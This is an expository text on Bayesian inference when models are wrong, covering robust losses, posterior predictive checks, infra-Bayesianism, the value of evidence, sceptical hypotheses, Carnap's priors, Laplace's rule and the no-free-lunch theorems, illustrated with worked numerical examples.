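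### Changing the measure of fit

A low learning rate w discounts all the data equally, so if a few data are wildly wrong, it discounts the good ones just as much. Suppose someone measures a bolt six times and records 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 100 centimetres, having left the decimal point out of the last reading. Her model assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Apart from a constant, a true length of 10 has a loss of 4,050, nearly all of it from the last reading, while a length of 25 has a loss of 3,375. With a flat prior, she prefers 25, although no reading is near it. Lowering w reduces both losses in the same proportion, so she still prefers 25.

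The traditional Bayesian remedy is a likelihood with heavier tails, such as Student's t-distribution. With the heaviest-tailed common form of that distribution, a reading 90 centimetres from the true length has a loss of only about 10, and the best estimate is close to 10 centimetres again. It can be hard to know how heavy the tails should be. Jewson cites a 2023 analysis that found regressions in which even the t-distribution's tails weren't heavy enough to stop outliers from affecting the estimates. Statisticians have responded by developing distributions with even heavier tails.

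The framework of Bissiri and colleagues also allows her to do without a likelihood. She can choose any loss that suits the quantity she wants to learn and use

posterior ∝ prior × e^(−w × loss)

To learn a median, she can use the distance between the proposed value and each reading as her loss. The total distance is smallest between 10.0 and 10.1, and the bad reading has no more influence than any other. But a loss, unlike a probability, has no natural scale. If she switches from centimetres to millimetres, every loss becomes ten times as large, which raises her likelihood ratios to the tenth power although she has learned nothing. She therefore needs a way to set w.

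Wu and Martin tested this approach on the problem of estimating how much a measurement such as blood pressure has to improve before a patient is more likely than not to feel better. Researchers can fit a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped curve for probabilities, and find where it crosses 1/2. They can also estimate the threshold without a curve, using a loss that counts the patients whom a proposed threshold puts on the wrong side. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true threshold when the real curve was far from logistic.

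| Measure of fit | Method for choosing w | 100 patients | 200 patients | 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic likelihood | Coverage calibration | 74% | 53% | 24% |
| Logistic likelihood | SafeBayes | 75% | 56% | 29% |
| Patients on the wrong side | Coverage calibration | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Patients on the wrong side | SafeBayes | 80% | 69% | 62% |

With the logistic likelihood, more data made the intervals less reliable, because they shrank around the wrong threshold and neither method widened them enough. Using the number of patients on the wrong side of the threshold instead fixed this when coverage calibration set w, but with 400 patients the intervals were almost three times as wide.

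Another option, proposed in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), is to keep the model but look for the member closest to the truth by some divergence other than KL. When no member is true, different divergences can pick different members. The owner of the smoke alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate considered only 1% and 30%, and KL divergence led her to 30%. *Total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, would lead her to 1%. That isn't obviously an improvement. If the alarm sounds in 95% of fires, the true likelihood ratio is 9.5 to 1 in favour of fire. She would overstate this tenfold if she believed 1%, but understate it only threefold if she believed 30%. Measures that ignore outliers give less weight to rare events, which may be what she cares about.

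### Adding models, or rejecting them all

An agent that allowed for every bias from 0 to 1 would need none of these corrections to learn that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Jewson agrees that a better model would solve many of the problems, but warns that it may be harder to interpret and compute, and that even very complex models can be misspecified. New models help if they relax the assumption that is wrong, but others can make matters worse. Grünwald and van Ommen's learner took longer to recover with 100 variables than with 50, and the extra variables didn't correct the false assumption that the noise had the same variance everywhere.

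To find that assumption, a statistician can run a *posterior predictive check*. She simulates new data from her posterior and sees whether they resemble the real data. Suppose a coin has landed heads 60 times in 100, and she considers only 0.2 and 0.8. She is almost certain of 0.8, but if she simulates 100 tosses with that bias, she will get 60 heads or fewer only about four times in a million. A bias of 0.2 does even worse, so she should reject the whole list. Bayes' rule alone can't tell her this. (Adding a noise model to the list can provide a crude version of the same check.)

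Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended this practice in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They argued that Bayesian statisticians make progress largely by testing their models, finding out how they fail and inventing better ones, and that Bayes' rule doesn't describe this process.

A standard complaint is that the check uses the same data twice, to fit the model and then to test it. A normal model with an unknown mean will reproduce the average of almost any data, so checking the average reveals nothing. The statistician has to check something the model wasn't free to fit. If the model fixes the standard deviation at 1 when it is really 2, the simulated measurements will be visibly less spread out than the real ones.

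Critics also point out that, with enough data, every model fails some check. Gelman and Shalizi can accept this, since they assume that all the models are false and want to know whether the failures matter. The statistician must still judge which failures matter, and rejecting a model doesn't give her a new one.

### Preparing for the worst case

An agent that can't find a good model may keep a set of likelihoods and judge each action by its worst expected result. Suppose it assumes only that the chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8 on every toss, and may change from one toss to the next. It will pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar on heads. It won't make the mistake of paying 75 cents, but if the chance of heads is 0.6, it will also turn down a 50-cent ticket that would earn it 10 cents on average.

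*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel began to publish in 2020, turns this idea into a theory of learning. They developed it for *non-realizable* settings, in which the true world isn't among the agent's hypotheses. This is normal for an agent that is part of a world too complicated for it to model. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, one hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is always between 0.2 and 0.5, and another that it is always between 0.5 and 0.8. If the chance is really 0.6, the second hypothesis is correct even though it doesn't specify 0.6. Enough tosses will rule out the first, and the agent will then pay up to 50 cents for the ticket. Until then, it weights each hypothesis by its prior probability and chooses the plan with the best weighted average of worst-case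 results.

The theory also changes how the agent updates. The cautious contestant in the Monty Hall problem could pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the car was behind door 1. She planned to buy it whichever door the host opened, then refused once he opened one. An infra-Bayesian contestant would keep two more numbers for each possible value of q (the host's chance of opening door 3 when the car is behind door 1): the probability of what she saw and the profit she expected from the case that didn't occur.

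Suppose the host opens door 3. If she buys the ticket, the plan is still worth about 3 cents for every q. If she refuses, the plan is worth only the profit she expected from the case where he opens door 2, which is (0.4 − 0.7q)/3 dollars. This is a loss of 10 cents if q is 1, so she buys the ticket as planned.

Her update now depends on what she wants and on what she would have done in a situation that never arose, so her beliefs are no longer separate from her values. A defender can reply that this happens only when the set contains more than one distribution. With a single distribution, the extra numbers affect every action equally, so the rule gives the same choices as Bayes' rule.

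The agent prepares for the worst only where its hypotheses leave the outcome open, which reduces the risk that it will be too timid in practice. It becomes bolder if a narrower hypothesis continues to fit the data. If one of its partial hypotheses is true and the agent can learn it, the agent should eventually do about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. There is no such guarantee if all its hypotheses are false, though a partial description is easier to get right than a complete one.

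*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that infra-Bayesian agents do better in the worst case than ordinary agents that learn from rewards. Infra-Bayesian agents are built to handle the worst case, so such an advantage wouldn't show that they also do better on average.

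## Giving an observation the same probability in every world

An agent that trusts none of its likelihoods can also disregard the observation altogether. In terms of Bayes' rule, this means giving the observation the same probability in every world, which has the same effect as a learning rate of zero. If that probability is c, then P(o) is c as well, because the average of identical numbers is that number. So, as long as c isn't zero,

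P(w | o) = c × P(w) / c = P(w)

The size of c makes no difference. One siren might sound on 99.9% of nights and another once a century, but if fires don't affect how often they sound, hearing either one gives no evidence about whether there is a fire.

Such an observation is also useless for deciding what to do. Suppose the woman with the smoke alarm loses $1,000 if she stays in bed during a fire, while going outside costs her $20 in lost sleep whether or not there is one. The probability of fire is 0.01, so without an alarm she stays in bed, at an average cost of $10 a night. With the detector described at the beginning, she goes outside when it sounds, and her average cost falls to 0.0293 × $20 + 0.0005 × $1,000, or about $1.09, which saves her $8.91 a night. If the detector sounded on 30% of nights whether or not there was a fire, she would stay in bed even when it sounded and save nothing.

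The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in 1967. Let U(a, w) be the value of action a in world w. Then

Σ_o max_a Σ_w P(o | w) P(w) U(a, w) ≥ max_a Σ_w P(w) U(a, w)

The left side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best action, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. Looking first can't be worse, since the agent could ignore what it saw. The two sides are equal if every possible observation has a flat likelihood, or if the same action is best whatever the agent sees. For example, if going outside cost the woman $400, she would stay in bed even when her good detector sounded, because staying would still cost only $324 on average. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

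Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that one of the theorem's assumptions is that observing something doesn't change it. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The theorem also calculates the benefit of evidence with the agent's own likelihoods, so an agent with bad likelihoods will never expect to lose by using them, even when it would do better to ignore the evidence.

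### Irrelevant evidence and unknown likelihoods

Someone who tests a well for pollution and ignores the colour of the test strips' box has judged that the colour has nothing to do with pollution. People also ignore evidence when they don't know what it means. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) describe a doctor who is deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but she doesn't know which, so she ignores the address.

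The difference shows when more evidence arrives. Suppose the city is divided into north and south. The doctor considers every possible proportion of tuberculosis patients who live in the north equally probable, and likewise for flu patients. Both proportions then average 1/2, so the first patient's address has a flat likelihood. Symmetric doubt about the test strips had the same effect. But if a patient from the north turns out to have tuberculosis, the doctor's estimate of the northern proportion rises to 2/3 for tuberculosis patients and stays at 1/2 for flu patients. The next northern address then multiplies the odds of tuberculosis by 4/3. After ten tuberculosis patients from the north and no flu patients, a northern address would multiply the odds by 11/6. A doctor who was certain that addresses are irrelevant would never start to use them, however many records she read.

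Ignoring the address also protects the doctor against the worst case. Suppose she knows that a third of such patients have tuberculosis. If she always diagnoses flu, she is wrong a third of the time, however disease and address are related. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other rule guarantees a lower expected loss. She also judges her own accuracy correctly, unlike many people who use bad likelihoods. If she instead updated under every possible relation, dilation would leave the probability of tuberculosis anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the address. To guard against the worst case, she would toss a coin and be wrong half the time. She would do better to pay not to be told the address. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem fails for agents with imprecise probabilities under the plausible theories of how they should decide.

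This defence of ignoring evidence requires that the stakes don't depend on the observation. Suppose two worlds are equally probable, and an agent that guesses the wrong one loses 1, or 2 if the sensor was also wrong. If the sensor is always wrong, an agent that ignores it loses 1 on average. An agent that guesses the opposite of the sensor's reading with probability 2/3, and otherwise follows it, loses only 2/3 on average, however reliable the sensor is.

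### When to ignore a sensor

Usually an agent has some idea of how good a sensor is, and has to decide whether to trust it. Suppose two worlds each have a prior of 1/2, and the agent assumes that a sensor reports the right one 90% of the time. After a report, it gives the reported world a probability of 0.9. If the sensor's true accuracy is a, the expected log loss in bits is

−a log₂ 0.9 − (1 − a) log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 − 3.17a

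An agent that ignores the report gives each world 1/2 and always loses 1 bit. Trusting the sensor is therefore better only if a is above about 0.73. Above that value, 0.9 is closer to the true accuracy in KL divergence than 0.5 is.

The table repeats the calculation for other assumed accuracies.

| Assumed accuracy | Trusting is better if the true accuracy is above | Bits saved if the assumption is right | Bits lost if the sensor is useless |
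|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.99 | 3.98 |

Trusting a sensor can reduce an agent's loss by at most 1 bit, because the agent had only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, but it can increase the loss without limit. An agent that is unsure how accurate its sensor is should therefore be especially reluctant to assume an accuracy close to 100%. If the sensor is perfect, an agent that assumed 90% loses only 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for an agent that ignored the sensor.

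The 73% threshold applies to log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the agent only has to name the more probable world, following the sensor helps whenever its accuracy is above 50%. With a squared-error penalty, the threshold is 70%.

The comparison also depends on the number of reports. Suppose the sensor is right 60% of the time, its errors are independent, and the agent still assumes 90%. The agent's expected loss is 1.42 bits after one report and 1.70 after ten, but only 0.26 after 100, because correct reports eventually outnumber wrong ones by a wide margin. An agent that ignored all 100 would still lose 1 bit. But if the sensor is right only 40% of the time, the expected loss from trusting 100 reports is about 64 bits. Ignoring evidence is the safer error when reports are few or might point the wrong way. It wastes the most information when the agent has many independent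 reports that are even slightly better than chance.

An agent that tries to learn the likelihood from a small sample can also do worse than one that ignores the evidence. In a calculation by Grünwald and Halpern, two outcomes are equally common and the observation is in fact irrelevant. The loss is 1.4 for wrongly predicting the first outcome and 1 for wrongly predicting the second. An agent that ignores the observation always predicts the second outcome and loses 0.5 on average. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over likelihoods and has seen four past cases predicts the first outcome about 35% of the time and loses about 0.57 on average. However, if the observation perfectly reveals the outcome, the agent that learns is always right, while the agent that ignores it still loses 0.5 on average.

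Grünwald and Halpern trace the agent's mistakes to its prior. A uniform prior over likelihoods assigns probability zero to the observation being exactly irrelevant, as do the other standard priors for people who claim to know nothing. They suggest giving irrelevance a prior of 1/2 and spreading the rest over the other possibilities. The data can then support or refute the hypothesis that the observation has the same probability in every world.

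### Dreams, demons and brains in vats

Philosophers have also come up with hypotheses that give our experiences the same probability as the ordinary view of the world does. *Skepticism* collects several examples. The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi dreams that he is a butterfly, then wonders whether he is a butterfly dreaming that he is Zhuangzi. Descartes considers an evil demon that deceives him about everything. In a modern version, scientists keep a brain in a vat and use a computer to give it the experiences of a normal life.

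If an ordinary world and a vat would both produce exactly the experiences somebody has, the likelihood ratio is 1 and stays at 1 whatever she observes. Big-world theories came close to this because they predict so many observers, but the vat scenario is designed to make the probabilities equal. No experiment could help settle the question, so the answer depends entirely on the priors. *1% Skepticism* recommends a probability of about 1% for all radically sceptical scenarios combined. Anyone who starts at 1% and accepts that these scenarios predict her experiences as well as an ordinary world does will stay at 1% for the rest of her life.

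Equal likelihoods don't make two hypotheses equally probable, so a sceptic can't conclude from them alone that we have no reason to believe in the ordinary world. Schwarz points out that induction already depends on unequal priors, because our evidence never entails our scientific theories. Anyone who learns from experience has to give a low prior to scenarios in which good scientific methods lead to false conclusions. We still need to explain why the ordinary world deserves the higher prior.

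One answer is that a world of objects in space explains our observations better. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, argues that such a world gives a systematic account of the spatial content of what we see. A table looks different from every side, and one shape explains all the views. The vat's computer could produce the same views, but it would probably need a description of the table's shape to do so. The vat hypothesis would then contain most of the description of an ordinary world, plus a vat, a computer and some scientists. A prior that penalizes every extra bit would make it much less probable.

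*Skepticism and elegance* (2013) objects that such arguments ignore the gap between an object's having a property and its appearing to have it. In the terms used here, the ordinary hypothesis needs a bridge rule from tables to experiences, and we have to count the length of that rule too. The objection seems fair, but it may not help the sceptic much, since the vat hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, from the brain's states to its experiences. A hypothesis in which a demon produces experiences directly might need only a very short bridge rule, but it would still have to describe all the experiences the demon produces.

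Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, accepts that simpler worlds should have higher priors but doubts that this is enough to answer the sceptic. A scientist who deceives a brain may himself be living in a simulation, whose makers may live in another, and so on without limit. The probabilities of these possibilities have to add up to 1, so Bradley argues that they must fall as the layers increase. The simplest possibility, that there is no deception, is then more probable than any particular number of layers. But he thinks it is only slightly more probable than one layer, and less probable than all the layered possibilities together.

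The argument that worlds become less probable with each layer of deception doesn't determine by how much. If each layer multiplies a world's probability by 0.9, the probability of no deception is only 10%. If each layer takes 10 more bits to describe and each bit halves the probability, the probability of no deception is 99.9%. Bradley's pessimism is justified only if another layer of deception adds very little complexity, at most one bit under this prior.

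Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, denies that the likelihoods are equal. The claim that I am a brain in a vat, attached to a computer, doesn't specify what the computer makes me experience, and nearly all possible sequences of experiences are meaningless. To illustrate this, Huemer programmed a computer to generate 200 images by filling a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours, and all of them looked like static. We seem to see lasting objects, which is therefore strong evidence against a deceiver hypothesis that doesn't specify our experiences.

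The sceptic can reply that the scientists want the brain to have coherent experiences. This makes the likelihood 1, but it lowers the prior by exactly the same factor:

P(vat and coherent) = P(vat) × P(coherent | vat)

Suppose the vat and the ordinary world each have a prior of 1/2, and that coherent experiences have a probability of 0.9 in the ordinary world and 0.001 in the vat. Coherence then favours the ordinary world by 900 to 1. If the sceptic considers only vats with coherent experiences, those vats have a prior of 0.0005, and the final odds are again 900 to 1.

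The figure of 0.001 is invented, and Huemer offers no estimate. He considers what the scientists might want instead of counting sequences of experiences. They might want to amuse the brain, give it pleasure, or show it nothing but purple, and even if they wanted to give it an ordinary life, their program would probably have bugs. This argument is weaker than the one about pixels. People rarely go to such trouble to produce static, so coherent experiences might be quite probable in a vat, although an experience as dull and free of errors as ours would still be improbable.

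Huemer also considers how the ordinary hypothesis avoids the same objection. It too gives a tiny probability to the exact experience of a yellowish tablecloth, since someone in an ordinary world could have seen countless other things. He therefore compares the hypotheses on broad features such as coherence. He also does not think it unfair to assume that the ordinary world contains lasting objects that obey laws, because the vat hypothesis assumes such objects too, including the vat itself.

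### The noise model

A deceiver that is equally likely to produce any experience is a noise model. It is a useful standard of comparison because other hypotheses can predict the data better or worse than it does.

Suppose an agent observes ten symbols, each of them A, B, C or D. The noise model gives any particular sequence a probability of 4^−10, or about one in a million. A rival model predicts each symbol in advance. It gives the predicted symbol a probability of 0.9 and each of the other three a probability of 1/30. If it gets k symbols right, its likelihood is

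0.9^k × (1/30)^(10 − k)

With six correct, this is about 6.6 × 10^−7, and the noise model is favoured by 1.5 to 1. With seven correct, it is about 1.8 × 10^−5, and the rival is favoured by 19 to 1.

Suppose the agent has three such models, which got six, five and four symbols right. Each additional correct symbol multiplies a model's likelihood by 27, so with equal priors the best of the three gets a probability of 96%, although it did worse than noise. As Gelman and Shalizi warn in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the posterior probabilities of the candidates don't reveal what is wrong with them. If the agent adds a noise model and gives all four the same prior, noise gets 58% and the best of the original three gets 40%. If that model continues to get 60% of symbols right, noise is 42 times as probable as it is after 100 symbols.

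This doesn't mean that the symbols are random, since a model that gets 60% right does far better than the 25% expected from guessing. The problem is that the model assigns its predictions too high a probability. A version that made the same predictions with a probability of 0.6 would be favored over noise by 15 to 1 after getting six out of ten symbols right.

Beating noise is also a low standard. The model that gives its predictions a probability of 0.9 beats noise with seven correct, but if it were true, it would get seven or fewer right only 7% of the time. A posterior predictive check can reveal such failures without a rival model. Arbital's *Strictly confused* describes a simpler version that needs only the probability of the exact data. If a coin is supposed to land heads 90% of the time, a typical sequence of 100 tosses should have a probability of about 10^−14. A sequence with 50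 heads has a probability of about 5 × 10^−53, so something must be wrong. The noise model can never fail this test, because it gives every sequence the same probability, so we can reject it only once somebody thinks of a better model.

An agent can use the noise model as a stand-in for "none of the above", the *catch-all* hypothesis whose likelihood nobody can calculate. The noise model often gives the observations too low a probability, because an unknown theory might predict a pattern that the noise model doesn't. For example, the noise model gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024. If the unknown theory is that the coin has some bias, and every bias is equally probable, the probability averaged over all biases is 1/11. So when the noise model does better than the agent's other hypotheses, the agent should treat that as a reason to look for new ones.

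The result also depends on which observations the agent counts as different. Suppose the rival model always predicts A. The table compares it with noise on the same ten symbols, recorded in three ways. In each case, the rival gives A a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other entries.

| Possible entries | Six As | Seven As |
|---|---|---|
| "A" or "other" | Noise wins by 18 to 1 | Noise wins by 2 to 1 |
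| Four letters | Noise wins by 1.5 to 1 | Rival wins by 19 to 1 |
| Twenty-six letters | Rival wins by 19,000 to 1 | Rival wins by 4.3 million to 1 |

The noise model gives A a probability of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/26, depending on the length of the list, while the rival always gives it 0.9. If each letter could also be red or blue, and both models gave the colours equal chances, both likelihoods would halve and the comparison between the models wouldn't change. But an agent can favour the rival by adding letters that never appear, because this lowers the probability the noise model gives to A. Huemer allows equal probabilities for the possible observations only when one way of dividing them is especially natural. The four letters may qualify if the agent knows that the source can produce only those four. For a photograph, the agent could count pixels, shapes or recognizable objects, and each choice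 would give a different noise model.

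## Giving every possible world the same prior probability

An agent with perfect likelihoods still needs priors. Giving every world the same prior seems neutral if the agent has no reason to favour any of them. When the worlds are few and broad, such as fire and no fire, the agent can still learn from what it observes. But if each world is a complete history, equal priors stop the agent from learning anything about what it hasn't yet seen.

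### Why the next draw stays at 1/2

An agent draws a ball from a bag, records whether it is black or white, puts it back, and does this 100 times. Let a world be the complete sequence of 100 colours. There are 2^100 such worlds, and each gets a prior of 2^−100. Every likelihood is 0 or 1, since each world either entails what the agent sees or rules it out.

Suppose the first ten balls are white. This eliminates all but one in every 1,024 worlds and leaves 2^90. The eleventh ball is white in exactly half of these, and they are all still equally probable, so

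P(white next | ten whites) = 2^89 / 2^90 = 1/2

The same happens after any number of draws of any colours, because each remaining world can be paired with another remaining world that differs only in the next draw. After 99 white balls, two worlds remain, and the last ball is white in one and black in the other.

"The next ball is white" is a composite hypothesis, so its likelihood is an average over many worlds. The average likelihood of drawing ten white balls is 1/1,024 whether the next ball is white or black. The agent has learned the colours of ten balls, but its observation has a flat likelihood for every question about later balls.

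An agent certain that the draws were independent tosses of a fair coin would also give each sequence a probability of (1/2)^100. Someone who has no idea what is in the bag, and expresses this with an equal prior over sequences, will therefore make the same bets and updates as someone who is sure that each draw is a fair toss. A person who was only nearly sure would be much easier to persuade. If she gave a prior of one in a million to the bag containing only white balls, then after 40 whites she would think an all-white bag about a million times as probable as fair tosses.

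The equal prior also commits the agent to strong beliefs about frequencies. About 96% of the sequences contain between 40 and 60 white balls, so the agent begins about 96% sure of a count in that range. Its probability for 90 or more whites is about 1.5 × 10^−17. If the draws go on forever, the agent is certain that the proportion of whites will settle at 1/2 and that no computer program could generate the sequence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's view that people who adopt this prior are certain in advance that the world is irregular. They also credit George Boole with pointing out in 1854 that an assumption of this kind makes past draws irrelevant to future ones.

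### Carnap's two measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to work out which priors allow an agent to learn. In *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), he compared two ways of treating possibilities equally. Method I gives every sequence the same prior. Method II gives every *count* the same prior, then divides that prior equally among the sequences that produce the count. The table applies both methods to three draws.

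| White balls | Sequences | Prior of each, method I | Prior of each, method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | WWW | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | WWB, WBW, BWW | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | WBB, BWB, BBW | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | BBB | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two white balls, only WWW and WWB remain. Under method I they are equally probable, so the third ball is white with probability 1/2. Under method II, WWW has a prior probability of 1/4 because it is the only sequence with three whites, while WWB has 1/12 because it is one of three equally probable sequences with two whites. The third ball is therefore white with probability (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4.

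Carnap lists Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and John Maynard Keynes (in one chapter of his book on probability) as defenders of method I. Carnap thought they had chosen wrongly because they had never stated what makes an inductive method reasonable. His own criterion was that, other things being equal, an event should be more probable the more often similar events have happened in similar circumstances. For example, we trust a drug more if it has helped more patients, and would think it unreasonable not to. Method II satisfies this criterion, but method I doesn't.

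Carnap did not derive the criterion from anything more basic. It also leaves a lot open, since he later found infinitely many methods that satisfy it. (Either method can contradict itself if the agent also divides a colour into shades, so Carnap applied each to one fixed list of colours.)

### Laplace's rule of succession

Method II leads to a simple formula. In n draws there can be anything from 0 to n whites, so each count has a prior of 1/(n + 1). The number of sequences with s whites is n! / (s!(n − s)!), so each of them has a prior of

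P(sequence) = s!(n − s)! / (n + 1)!

If the next ball is white, the agent has seen a sequence of n + 1 draws with s + 1 whites, which has a prior of (s + 1)!(n − s)! / (n + 2)!. Dividing this by the prior of the shorter sequence gives

P(white next | s whites in n draws) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

*Laplace's rule of succession* gives a probability of 11/12 that the next ball is white after ten whites in ten draws. The rule follows from giving every possible proportion of white balls the same prior probability. Under the same assumption about a coin's bias, the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/11 and that of eleven in a row is 1/12. The probability of an eleventh head after ten is therefore 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12.

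The rule works as though the agent had already seen one white ball and one black one. If it had started with 50 imaginary draws of each instead, the formula would be (s + 50) / (n + 100), and drawing ten whites in a row would raise the probability of another white only to 55%. The more imaginary draws the agent starts with, the more slowly it learns. An equal prior over sequences is the limit, where no amount of real data changes the probability of the next draw.

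Laplace's rule has its own defect. After n whites in a row, it gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + m + 1) that the next m balls are all white. Someone who had drawn a million balls, all white, would therefore give only about an even chance to the next million all being white, and zero probability to every future ball being white. To avoid this, an agent has to reserve some of its prior probability for the hypothesis that there are no black balls.

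### Exchangeable priors

A prior is *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, not on their order. Both of Carnap's methods are exchangeable, so exchangeability doesn't guarantee learning. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a prior is exchangeable for sequences of every length, the agent bets as if the bag had a fixed but unknown proportion of white balls and the draws were independent given that proportion. Method I prevents learning because it amounts to certainty that the proportion is 1/2, while method II spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 1. If the agent gives some probability to every range of proportions, its probability that the next ball is white will approach the frequency of white balls it has observed.

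For a short sequence, an exchangeable prior can even make an agent expect the opposite of what it has seen. Suppose the agent draws balls without replacement from a bag of two white balls and two black ones. All six possible color orders are equally probable. The first ball is white with probability 1/2, but if it is white, the probability that the second is white correctly falls to 1/3, because only one of the three remaining balls is white.

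Exchangeable priors ignore every pattern that depends on order. If 100 draws alternate strictly between black and white, Laplace's rule gives the next ball a probability of 51/102, or 1/2, of being white, even though the alternation makes its color easy to predict.

### A prior determines how an agent learns

An agent could hold any of the priors above and give the first ball a probability of 1/2 of being white. If that ball is white, the agent's probability that the second is also white is then 1/2 under method I, 2/3 under method II and 1/3 for the bag of four. So we can't predict from an agent's probability for the first ball alone how seeing that ball will change its probability for the second.

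Tyrrell_McAllister (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Priors as Mathematical Objects* reproduces a summary of a 2007 post in which Yudkowsky treats a prior as a probability distribution over sequences of observations. One could in principle write this out as a giant look-up table, of which the table of three draws is a small example. To update, the agent crosses out the sequences that didn't happen and rescales the rest, so the original table already contains its response to everything it could see. The prior therefore determines how the agent learns, and some priors prevent it from learning at all.

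What a rational agent would believe before it had any evidence matters, even though nobody is ever in that position, because those prior beliefs determine what later evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* compares Carnap's measures to the beliefs such an agent would start with. *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* points out that under some priors, all the evidence you now have strongly indicates that John McCain won the 2008 American presidential election. If those priors are unreasonable, it can't be because they conflict with your evidence.

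### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved several results about learning algorithms that became known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald introduce them with an example about whether breakfasts are tasty, and the example works just as well with three draws from a bag.

A prediction algorithm guesses the colour of each ball from the colours before it. It needs a guess for the first ball, one for each of the two colours that may precede the second, and one for each of the four pairs that may precede the third. That makes seven guesses and 2^7, or 128, possible algorithms. For any algorithm, each of the eight sequences produces a different pattern of right and wrong guesses, and there are only eight such patterns. Every algorithm therefore gets all three balls right in one sequence, two right in three sequences,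 one right in three, and none right in one. If the sequences are equally probable, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average.

Wolpert's own setting is more general. An algorithm tries to learn a function f, which assigns an output to every possible input. It sees m examples and then guesses the outputs for inputs that were not among them. Its cost C is its average error on these unseen inputs. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives one version of the theorem as

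Σ_f P(C | f, m) is the same for every learning algorithm

The sum runs over all possible functions and gives each the same weight. Suppose there are eight possible inputs and two possible outputs, which makes 256 functions. Once the algorithm has seen the outputs for six inputs, four functions remain, one for each way of filling in the other two outputs. Whatever the algorithm guesses for those two outputs, it gets both right for one of the remaining functions, one right for two of them, and neither right for the last.

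This is the no-learning result again, with inputs in place of positions in the sequence of draws and outputs in place of colours. The examples eliminate functions just as the drawn balls eliminated sequences, and the remaining functions are evenly split on the unseen outputs. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, describes Wolpert's theorem as a generalization of the fact that an equal prior over sequences keeps the probability of the next event at 1/2.

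The theorem has a striking consequence for *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between algorithms. A statistician holds back some of her data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and picks the one that best predicts the data she held back. *Anti-cross-validation* picks the one that predicts the held-back data worst. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, averaged over all functions, anti-cross-validation does as well on unseen inputs as cross-validation. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that functions for which anti-cross-validation wins are hard to construct. He doesn't recommend it, but points out that nobody has managed to state formally the assumption that makes cross-validation better.

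The theorem also depends on how one measures errors, and it holds if every wrong guess counts equally. Suppose instead that the agent states a probability for white and its penalty is the square of its error. A forecast of 1/2 always gets a penalty of 0.25. A forecast of 0.9 gets 0.01 if the ball is white and 0.81 if it is black, which averages 0.41. So even with an equal prior over sequences, some algorithms do better than others under this penalty, and the best one always forecasts 1/2.

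### Whether the theorems discredit induction

Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic alone can't justify it, because a world that suddenly changes involves no contradiction. Anyone who argues from experience that the future will resemble the past because it has done so before is already assuming what she is trying to prove.

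The theorem has an obvious weakness as a general verdict on learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and under that assumption it is no surprise that all algorithms do equally well.

Wolpert replies that he uses the equal prior as a mathematical tool, not as an assumption about the real world. Saying that the real world isn't uniform doesn't show which algorithm its particular non-uniformity favours. He also proves a version that averages over all possible *priors*. If one algorithm does better than another under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the rest.

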